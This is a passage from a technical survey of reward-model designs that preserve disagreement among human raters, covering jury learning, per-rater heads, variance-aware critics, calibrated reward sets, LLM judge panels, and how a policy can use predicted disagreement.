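Suppose a comment says that nobody over 65 should be allowed to vote. The model predicts an average toxicity rating of 1.6 from raters over 65 and 0.6 from raters under 35. (These numbers are invented.) The platform removes any comment with a verdict of 1 or more.

| Jurors under 35 | Jurors over 65 | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.93 | Keep |
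| 7 | 5 | 1.02 | Remove |
| 6 | 6 | 1.10 | Remove |

A jury of eight younger and four older people keeps the comment, but a jury of six younger and six older people removes it, even though no juror has changed their mind.

The smallest change that reverses the first jury's verdict is to replace one younger juror with an older one. Gordon and colleagues' system finds such changes automatically. If p_k is the number of seats that group k holds now and q_k is the number it would hold on the new jury, the system minimises

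Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

while keeping twelve seats in total and requiring the new jury's average to fall on the other side of the threshold. For the example, the minimum is 1² + 1² = 2. A verdict that one seat can reverse is obviously less secure than one that would need six.

Individual jurors also differ from their group's average. If their predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, roughly 40% of the juries with eight younger members would vote to remove the comment, depending on which people the system drew. The verdict would still be to keep it, so a developer who reads only the verdict would miss this disagreement, just as they would with a single score.

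Unlike real jurors, simulated jurors don't deliberate. If one of them represents a rater who would recognise "cosmopolitan" as a coded insult, that rater can't explain it to the other eleven, and the system counts their knowledge as one vote in twelve.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to design juries. This was a survey about an imaginary platform, although they describe it as a field evaluation. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers excluded two moderators who had used "Other" to mean "anyone" and analysed the remaining 16 juries.

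White raters made up 74% of the implicit jury in the original ratings. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The system's predictions of the chosen jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model trained on combined labels.

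On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary model's on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments whose verdict stayed the same.

The 13.6% figure means that a moderator who switches from a standard classifier to a chosen jury should expect different decisions on about one comment in seven. It combines the effect of the moderators' choices with the effect of changing models, so some verdicts would probably have differed even if the jury had matched the original raters exactly. Nobody checked whether the communities would have preferred the new verdicts.

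### Separate heads on disputed hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tests separate heads on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts in which three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. It compares a model trained on majority labels, a model trained on the share of raters who chose each label, and a model with a head for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The third model's answer is the average of its heads' predictions.

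| | Majority labels | Shares of labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Disputed posts where the model sided with a minority rater | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

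The last row covers posts that some raters labeled hate speech and others labeled offensive, but none labeled normal. These made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test data. When the model with separate heads was wrong about one of these posts, it was much less confident than the model trained on majority labels. The model with separate heads was no more accurate overall, and it was less accurate on disputed posts.

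Separate heads for each rater don't seem to have lost accuracy simply by departing from the majority label, as a critic meant to preserve minority views could. They matched a minority rater's label only slightly more often than a critic trained on majority labels did. The study treats the remaining 70% or so of predictions as aligned with the majority.

Averaging is a likely cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Each post had three raters, but the model averaged 106 heads, so if one head had learned an unusual view, it would have had little effect on the result. Averaging also tends to lower confidence whenever heads differ. The drop in confidence would be a more useful warning if it were larger on disputed posts than on agreed ones, but the comparison covers only mistakes on disputed posts.

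Much of the disagreement in HateXplain looks real. Raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, and 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive highlighted substantially overlapping words. Some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap makes misreading a less likely explanation, although it is unsurprising in short posts with one obvious slur.

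### Which raters a critic can predict

A more direct test of a per-rater critic is to compare each prediction with the label that rater gave. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 algorithms this way on 46 English datasets. They include several with a shared encoder and separate heads, and others that fill in missing ratings from patterns in the existing ones.

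For each rater, the researchers measured how often other people labeled the same text differently. The more a rater disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that rater's labels. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with an increase in squared error equal to 2.5% of the squared range of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, this adds 0.4 to the squared error, which would raise a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2 points. The pattern held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

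So these critics are least accurate for raters who often disagree with the majority, the people they are meant to represent better. This is partly unavoidable, because someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish these raters from those who consistently apply an unusual standard, which a good critic should be able to learn. Asking raters to rate the same items again would help tell the two groups apart.

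Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected predictions to be worse for people who had rated fewer texts, but found no significant effect. This finding is correlational, since they didn't remove anyone's labels to test whether predictions changed, and people who rate many texts may differ in other ways from people who rate few.

### New texts and new people

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested the algorithms only on texts that already had at least one rating in the training data. A critic that scores a policy's outputs rarely has existing ratings for them, because the policy keeps generating new texts.

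*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) tested predictions for new texts and new people separately. The data were 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people on a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers tried five ways of representing a person, most of which used comments the person had written about other conflicts.

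When both the people and the conflicts had appeared in training, the methods predicted 84% to 86% of verdicts. With new people, four of the five still managed 84% to 86%. With new conflicts, all five fell to between 67% and 70%, while always guessing "not in the wrong" would have scored 71%. (They did identify the less common verdict better than that strategy would.)

The success with new people is less impressive than it looks. One of the four methods was given only an identifying number for each person, and a number that never appeared in training carries no information about that person. The method still predicted 84% of new people's verdicts correctly, presumably because its training data included other people's verdicts on the same conflicts.

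These were small language models by current standards, and newer ones may perform better on unfamiliar situations. Jury learning also did well on new comments, perhaps because a rater's general strictness carries over between comments. Whether a rater sides with the mother-in-law in a family dispute depends more on the story than on the rater's strictness.

### Too few labels per person

The most practical objection to per-rater critics is that most raters label too few items for a model to learn their views. *Dealing with Disagreements* found that heads predicted such raters' labels poorly. The HateXplain researchers left out raters with fewer than 50 training posts. Plepi and colleagues found that predictions on new conflicts were slightly better for people with more labels (a correlation of about 0.2), whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant benefit. Both results are consistent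 with a small benefit.

Profiles reduce the problem by using information from similar raters, but Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely on this information too much. If it has little data on someone, it may predict that they will rate like the people they resemble, and miss the unusual view that made them worth predicting. That would also help explain why Lowmanstone's algorithms did worse on such raters.

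Belay and colleagues instead group raters who label similarly. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters on the texts both labelled, then use a clustering algorithm to form the groups. They take a majority label within each group, train one model or head per group, and usually end with a majority vote among three groups. In a collection of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one of eleven raters had supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%, so individual models for some raters had very little training data. With a shared encoder, group heads scored higher than individual heads on 11 of the 15 datasets where the researchers compared them.

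They scored both methods against majority labels, so their results show that grouping helps predict the majority but leave open whether it preserves minority views. Grouping also adds two votes, one within each group and one between groups. The eleven Nigerian Pidgin raters formed groups of three, three and five. If two raters in each group of three share a view, those four can outvote the other seven.

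People who have never rated anything are even harder to predict. A critic can guess their ratings from their group, from other things they have written, or from a few examples they rate first. Jury learning avoids the problem by predicting the original raters and letting them stand in for users, but its juries can include only the kinds of people who rated the data. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' descriptions of jury seats because too few raters fitted them, and their system prompts developers to collect more ratings in such cases.

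### Private opinions

A critic that predicts a named person's judgements also records that person's views. Jury learning works best with details such as race, religion and politics, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover these details from the model or link them to other records. They suggest telling raters about the risk and using differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one individual. Plepi and colleagues worry that similar methods could profile people's moral opinions, and want users to be able to refuse.

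Lowmanstone and colleagues used no demographic information, and suggest that people can withhold ratings without getting much worse predictions. This is reassuring for people who want a critic to represent them, but less so for those who don't want a company to know what they think, because it implies that a few ratings may reveal nearly as much as many.

### Groups and simulated people in place of raters

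A person's demographic group is a poor guide to their ratings, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found with offensiveness. A developer who knows only that a user is a 70-year-old woman can't reliably predict her ratings. Xu and Jurgens add that on tasks with less social content, such as judging how similar two words are, group membership often doesn't explain the differences between raters at all.

Jury learning uses group labels to select jurors but predicts each juror individually, and the errors in the table above support that choice. The interface also shows where each juror falls within their group. As Gordon and colleagues admit, the jury's single verdict can still mislead, because it doesn't show how much the result depended on which members of a group happened to be selected.

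Simulated raters replace people altogether, which removes most of the privacy problem, and they can label any number of texts, which removes the shortage of labels. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, to rate 2,000 chatbot answers. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings from the scores of ten LLM judges, each of which assessed one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity.

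When each answer had a rating from one randomly chosen character, the model explained 58% of the variation in ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges. The model had no information about which character gave each rating, so it could only learn a compromise between them. It explained about 70% when the target was the average of all 14 characters. Models trained for a single character explained between 44% (the child) and 69% (the student).

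All these figures measure agreement with ratings that a language model produced. They can't show whether a real child or professor would have rated the answers that way, or whether the characters were stereotypes. Models predicted human disagreement badly in the experiments by Ni and Inoshita and their colleagues, so a developer should compare simulated ratings with real people's before training a critic on the simulated ones. In preliminary experiments, Lowmanstone and colleagues found that using LLMs to fill in missing ratings was too expensive and no more accurate than existing methods.

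### Who fills the seats

Jury learning gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the jury. A platform could leave out a group that often objects to its decisions, or seat people who enjoy the comments it ought to remove. Gordon and colleagues concede that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also foresee that a company might blame the jury for unpopular decisions, but insist that the company remains responsible.

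Gordon and colleagues' main reply is that every classifier already has a jury. In ordinary training, the jury is whoever happened to take the rating job, and few people ever find out who they were. Outsiders can at least object to an explicit jury. The researchers want companies to publish the jury's composition and let anyone try alternatives. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case argues that the other side removed a juror on impermissible grounds.

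Publishing how the jury is chosen matters more when the jury changes from one comment to the next. For example, the system lets a developer reserve half the seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo, or for Black jurors when it mentions Black Lives Matter. Such rules can bring in the people with the most at stake, but the developer decides which topics trigger a rule and who counts as affected.

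None of these safeguards is part of the algorithm, so a company can use jury learning and keep the jury secret. The search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses its verdict could then serve the company instead of its critics. An outsider could use the search to show that changing a single seat would have kept a comment up, but the company can also use it to find which seat to change to get the verdict it wants.

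## Critics that output a spread of scores or several rewards

Training a per-rater critic requires a record of who gave each label, which many published collections of ratings don't include. Without one, a developer can still represent some of the disagreement by training either a critic that outputs a range of scores for each response or several reward models that rank responses differently.

### A mean and a spread for each response

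Ordinary reward models allow ratings to vary, but only by the same amount for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each response's quality varies randomly around its score along a curve whose shape is the same for all responses. A response that everyone finds adequate and one that half the raters love and half hate then have curves of the same width, which can differ only in position.

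Siththaranjan and colleagues let the width of the spread vary to account for hidden context, their term for anything that influences a rating but isn't among the critic's inputs. If the critic sees only the text, hidden context includes the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following and momentary lapses of attention.

Their mean-and-variance critic gives each response a mean score m and a spread s (a standard deviation), and treats any one rater's score as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

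P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. On the pet prompt, if A's mean is 0.5 above B's and both responses have a spread of 1.41, the fraction is 0.25 and the chance is 60%. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The spread is supposed to capture hidden context and not a shortage of data, so collecting more ratings wouldn't make it shrink to zero. But it includes random lapses as well as differences of opinion.

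Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the critic on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged about half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between the responses' mean scores, and attributed the rest to hidden context. The share was 0.89 for a critic trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 for a critic trained on both without labels showing which was which. This measure can therefore show that a collection mixes two standards, which is much easier than finding the individual pairs that divide people.

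### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The original training method uses only which response won. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and the strength of each preference. In their method, a rater whose scores for A and B are within 0.5 of each other calls the pair a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the normal curve in each range is the predicted share of raters choosing that label, and training brings these shares closer to the labels raters gave. Because raters tend to score similar responses alike, the training formula also lets the two scores vary together, more strongly when more raters called the pair a tie.

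For HelpSteer2, where raters had scored each response separately, the researchers also trained a five-class critic. It predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

They then tested how well each critic picked out pairs on which raters had strong, opposing preferences. The mean-and-variance critic flags a pair when the two means are close compared with the spreads. The five-class critic multiplies the predicted chance of a 1 by the predicted chance of a 5. As before, a detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

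| Critic | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Preferences predicted, MultiPref | Preferences predicted, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, original training | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-class | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 65.9% |

All three did better at this than single-score critics, which were slightly worse than chance. Critics trained by the original method were much worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at predicting which response a rater would prefer, but the mean-and-variance critic trained by the newer method matched it. On HelpSteer2, the newer method hardly improved detection.

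### Why detection remains modest

Even a critic with the best of these scores, 0.648, would be poor at flagging pairs that strongly divide raters. Such pairs make up 15% of HelpSteer2, or 150 in every 1,000. Suppose the critic's warning scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for divided pairs and one for the rest, and the developer lets the critic wrongly flag 20% of the rest. It would then flag 57 of the 150 divided pairs and 170 others, so only a quarter of the flagged pairs would have strongly divided raters.

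Part of the problem is that each pair has only three to five raters. If the population is evenly split, four raters will all agree one time in eight. If 90% of people prefer the same response, at least one of four raters will dissent about a third of the time. A critic can't predict this chance variation from the text, so even a perfect model of the population would score below 1.

The text also contains few clues to who the raters are. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict how much people's ratings of a text would vary. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxic comments. The hate speech collection had about eleven raters per text and the others only four or five, so more raters may have helped, although the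 collections also differ in other ways. Texts that drew ratings from opposite ends of the scale, which are the most likely to be contested cases, were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided their ratings were.

A normal curve is also the wrong shape for raters split into two opposed camps. If four raters give a response 1, 1, 5 and 5, the matching curve has a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, so it peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. A five-class critic can predict many 1s and 5s with little in between, which may be why it did better on HelpSteer2.

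*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2 received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The paper's critic assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. It repeats this with new noise to get different scores, and 32 of them make up the predicted distribution.

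The critic's scores fell into separate clusters for 38% of the responses whose human ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings. So the clusters follow human disagreement, but loosely. By these figures, about a third of the responses with clustered scores had polarised raters, compared with a quarter of all responses. On helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to people's ratings than a baseline that gives every response the collection's overall distribution, but on correctness the baseline was closer by two of the three measures. Each training example carried one set of scores, so some clusters may reflect the critic's uncertainty about an unfamiliar response rather than disagreement among people.

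### Two settings with the same preference rate

When raters can only choose A or B, their choices may not reveal how wide the spread is. In the example above, A's mean is 0.5 above B's and the combined spread (the square root in the formula) is 2. Dividing both numbers by four leaves the fraction at 0.25, so a critic with either setting predicts that 60% of raters will choose A. With Zhang's cut-offs, however, the two settings predict very different opinions.

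| Rater's opinion | Gap 0.5, combined spread 2 | Gap 0.125, combined spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 0.3% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 22% |
| Tie | 19% | 67% |
| B slightly better | 15% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Would choose A if forced | 60% | 60% |

In the first setting, nearly half of raters have strong but opposing preferences. In the second, most raters think the responses are about equally good. A developer can't tell from forced choices on this pair which setting applies.

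Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the general problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the predicted preference rates unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. If raters compared each response with many others, the results could in theory determine everything except that multiplier and constant. But a typical prompt has only two responses, so the critic has to estimate the rest from other prompts. Recording ties and strengths of preference helps, as the table shows, because the cut-offs are fixed, so shrinking the means and spreads together changes the critic's predictions.

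Fang and colleagues solve the problem with anchors, which are two extra yes-or-no labels on single responses. One label records whether the response is above a low standard and the other whether it is above a high one, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let t₁ and t₂ be the two standards, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that a rater puts the response above each. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

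s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = t₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If 69% of raters put a response above the low standard and 31% put it above the high one, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 0. If the shares for a second response are 97.7% and 2.3%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is only 0.5. The first response has a larger spread because 31% of raters call it good and 31% call it bad, while about 95% call the second one normal.

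The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Existing preference datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or with LLM judges. The formula depends on how a population of raters would divide among the three categories, but a model's score puts each response in just one. The resulting spread may therefore have little to do with human disagreement.

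The critics with anchors were more accurate. With a three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry critic chose the right response on 72% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A mean-and-variance critic scored 73% without anchors and 78% to 82% with them. Gains on a second benchmark were smaller and less consistent. But the anchored critics, unlike the others, had also learned from a strong model's assessment of each response, and that alone might explain the improvement. Fang and colleagues checked that the method recovers the true spreads in simulated data, but they didn't compare the spreads on real data with how much people disagreed.

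### Several rewards that match the vote

A developer can train several critics that each output a single score, instead of one critic that outputs a spread. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such a set, called pairwise calibration. For every pair of responses A and B, the share of critics that score A above B should equal the share of raters who prefer A.

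If raters split 70/30 in favour of response A over response B, then seven of ten equally weighted rewards should score A higher and three should score B higher. The size of each gap in scores doesn't matter. Halpern and colleagues measure the error on a pair as the squared difference between the share of raters who favour A and the share of rewards that do. If six of the ten rewards favour A, the error is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. A single reward model has to put one response first, so its share is always 0% or 100%, and its smallest possible error on this pair is 0.3², or 0.09.

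This keeps the proportions but can lose the information about who dissented. Suppose the same ten people judge two prompts and split 70/30 on both. The three dissenters may be the same people each time, perhaps because they share a moral view, or a different three on each prompt. Both patterns produce the same percentages, so a set of rewards based on either one has the same calibration error. One of the ten rewards could therefore combine opinions that no actual rater holds together. Halpern and colleagues accept this, citing earlier proofs that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences fit the same percentages, and aim only to find one that fits.

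The reasons for dissent disappear too, so a perfectly calibrated set reproduces raters' mistakes as faithfully as their sincere objections.

Matching how a group splits on every pair of responses doesn't guarantee matching how it chooses among three or more, either. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody puts y first. In a second group, each of the six possible rankings is equally common, so every pair still splits 50/50, but a third of the people put y first. As Halpern and colleagues note, a developer would have to ask for rankings or favourites from sets larger than two to tell such groups apart.

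A calibrated set can be fairly small. The researchers prove that the number of rewards needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on how many raters there are. In their guarantee, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of rewards. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect set (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with exactly known percentages.

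In practice, the method builds the set of rewards one at a time. The first reward learns from the share of votes for each response. The next learns from the remaining difference between the raters' shares and the set's, so it concentrates on the pairs that the set gets most wrong. The method then adjusts the weights of all the rewards and repeats.

Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight rewards on each of four collections. On new prompts, sets of only two to four often had a lower error than any single reward could achieve, even one that always sided with the majority. But two equally weighted rewards that always disagree, and so uselessly predict 50/50 for every pair, would also beat the best single reward whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so the result means little there. It is better evidence on TL;DR, where the average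 is 84%. The average is also above 75% on PersonalLLM, but its votes come from models, not people.

The researchers also worried that a set might include a reward that reflects extreme views, and proved that a developer can remove such outliers without losing much calibration. They define an outlier by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater. A reward that faithfully represents a small group with unusual opinions could therefore count as an outlier, and removing it might discard a view the method was meant to keep.

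### Why a panel of LLM judges is different

A developer could also have nine LLM judges vote and treat a seven-to-two split as a sign that people would disagree. The split resembles the output of a calibrated set of rewards, but nobody has adjusted the judges' votes to match how people vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human labels per item. Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it departed from the most common human label, and calculated how strongly each two judges' errors were correlated. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

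k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of questions, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

The result was similar with different prompts and on a task of choosing between two responses. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Dawid and Skene's method for weighting raters barely helped, since it can't recover information that none of the votes contain.

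For comparison, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew labels at random from the 100 on each question, which leaves out any tendency of the same people to make the same mistakes or share an outlook across questions.

On a disputed question, a judge that Kohli counts as wrong may only have taken a minority view. But the judges' errors were also correlated on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and on those questions the panel of nine was worth 2.7 independent votes. If all nine judges choose an answer that most people reject, a developer who relied on the panel would see no disagreement and mistake the minority answer for the consensus.

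A panel can still help find correct answers. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, outperformed every individual judge, though the one in Kohli's tests did no better than its best member. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges, some of them the same model with different prompts, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families.

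More independent judges would make a panel more accurate on questions with a correct answer, but they wouldn't make it a sample of public opinion. Two pet owners who differ over what counts as cruelty have different values, whereas two models may give different verdicts because one misread the response. *Judging the Judges* (2026) treats disagreement between models as a fault in the measurement. When two judges strongly disagree about an answer, the paper's training method replaces that answer's reward with the average for the group, so the answer has no effect on the policy. This is reasonable if one judge has misapplied a rubric, but applying the same rule to human ratings would remove the contested cases.

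A single model can supply a rough substitute for missing human votes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew ten verdicts on each training pair from one model, then trained a critic to score the two answers further apart when the verdicts agreed. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the critic's predictions and the estimated division of opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But those estimates came from three people guessing how ten others would vote, rather than from actual votes. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent groups of users, and suggest the method for cases where collecting more human labels would cost too much.

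### The data that each design needs

The designs differ in what a developer has to collect and in what information they can supply when training or checking a policy.

| Design | Data needed | Information available for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance critic | Comparisons, preferably with ties and strengths, or with coarse quality labels as anchors | A response's average score and how much ratings of it are likely to vary |
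| Five-class critic | Several people's ratings of each response | Whether ratings are likely to gather at both ends of the scale |
| Several calibrated rewards | Several people's votes on each pair | The share of people likely to prefer each response |
| Per-rater critic | Many labels from each person, with a record of who gave them | Which raters are likely to object |
| Panel of LLM judges | No new human ratings | How far a few models agree |

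A developer who already has several votes per pair can train a calibrated set of rewards without collecting more labels, but would learn only the size of the minority on each pair. The developer needs rater identifiers to find out whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

None of these designs can distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who choose at random if the training data consists of anonymous forced choices. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50/50 vote fits both explanations equally well, and also fits a tie that the form didn't let raters record.

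A tie option and repeat questions to the same people can tell the three apart, and the repeat answers also show how large the firm division is. If V is the variation between raters' settled leanings, with votes counted as +1 and −1, then

V = 2 × (chance that two people disagree − chance that one person's two answers disagree)

When raters split 60/40, two chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If nobody changes their answer when asked again, V is 0.96, the highest value possible for that split. If raters also change their own answers 48% of the time, V is 0 and they all share the same slight preference.

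Measuring V accurately for a single pair takes far more ratings than most collections have. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes on each question and up to 64 pairs of repeated answers. They suggest collecting repeated answers only on a smaller sample and ordinary votes on the rest. A critic would then have to learn from that sample which kinds of prompt produce lasting disagreement, and generalize to prompts without repeated answers.

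## What the policy can do when the critic keeps the disagreement

A critic can predict that two of four raters would object to a response, but the policy has to give its user one response, and the standard training objective uses a single reward for it. If the developer averages the critic's predictions, a response with predicted scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 earns the same reward as one with predicted scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3, so training doesn't favour either one.

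To use the disagreement, the developer has to choose a rule that treats those two responses differently.

### Leaving contested items out

The simplest rule is to train only where raters or judges agree. *Judging the Judges* tests this with LLM judges. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Two judges scored each answer under a rubric written for that question, and an answer had no effect on the policy if the two scores were too far apart. Some versions also gave more weight to the judge with the more certain score. The table gives results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

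| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges did not beat the better of the two, but dropping the most disputed answers (about 5%) did. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader of the test answers, which could have favoured the method, but a judge from another model family also ranked the method first. On science questions with known answers, the method scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

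The gain also depends on how many answers the developer drops. On a subset of 1,000 medical questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 14% to 0.251. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should give a lower score than dropping none. The researchers repeated their training runs only for the science questions, so chance may explain part of the medical results.

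The researchers warn that the rule can also discard the rating of the one judge who noticed a real danger. Suppose an answer recommends two drugs that are dangerous together. One judge notices and gives it a 1, while the other misses it and gives it a 5. The average of 3 is probably lower than the scores of other answers to the question, so training on the average would make the dangerous answer less likely. Dropping the answer removes even this weak correction.

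The rule has another drawback with human raters. If a developer drops the pet prompt, the policy still has to respond when an owner asks the question, and its answer will depend on the tendencies of its starting model and on whatever it learned from other prompts. Contested items can also be most of the data, as they were in the study by Ali and colleagues. Giving contested items less weight is a milder version of the rule, but it weakens the majority's votes as much as the minority's.

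### Penalising variance

A developer can instead keep contested items and subtract something from the reward when predicted ratings vary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives how much to subtract if the possible rewards follow a normal curve:

adjusted reward = μ − σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and β is the KL coefficient. If β is 1, the response rated 1, 1, 5, 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its adjusted reward is 1. The response that everyone rated 3 has a variance of 0, so its adjusted reward stays at 3.

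At a more typical β of 0.1, however, the divisive response would get −17, although no rater gave it less than 1. Four ratings at the ends of a scale don't follow a normal curve. The paper's general formula doesn't need that assumption:

adjusted reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

For the divisive response, this gives 1.68 when β is 1 and 1.07 when β is 0.1. The result approaches the lowest rating anyone gave as β shrinks and the mean as β grows.

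The simpler formula also wrongly penalizes a response when one rater likes it more than the others do. A response rated 3, 3, 3, 5 has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.75. With β at 0.5, its adjusted reward is 2.75, so the policy would learn to prefer a response that everyone rated 3, even though the first response got the same ratings from three raters and a higher one from the fourth. The general formula avoids this problem because raising any single rating always raises the result.

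Both formulas were derived for a different problem, in which the variance represents uncertainty about the true reward and the penalty stops the policy from exploiting responses that a critic may have overrated. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that a variance-aware method made trained policies less likely to do worse than the model they started from. When the variance comes from people's opinions, the same penalty steers the policy away from anything that divides them, including a joke that half the raters love. If the critic doesn't separate uncertainty from disagreement, the policy is penalised for both.

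The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. *RVPO* (2026) penalises variation between several objectives for medical answers. Its results rose and fell irregularly as the penalty grew, but each setting had only one training run. The paper also warns that such a penalty enforces the criteria of every reward model, even a biased or malicious one.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) introduced a rule that economists call maximin, under which the policy serves whichever group is least satisfied. The developer trains a reward model for each group of raters, and the policy π then maximises

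min over groups u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The pet prompt shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose the policy can also write a response C, which explains how to restrain a dog without hurting it. (The scores are invented.)

| Response | Three raters who preferred A | Two raters who preferred B | Mean of all five | Lower group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, declines to list methods | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
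| B, lists methods | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| C, safe restraint | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

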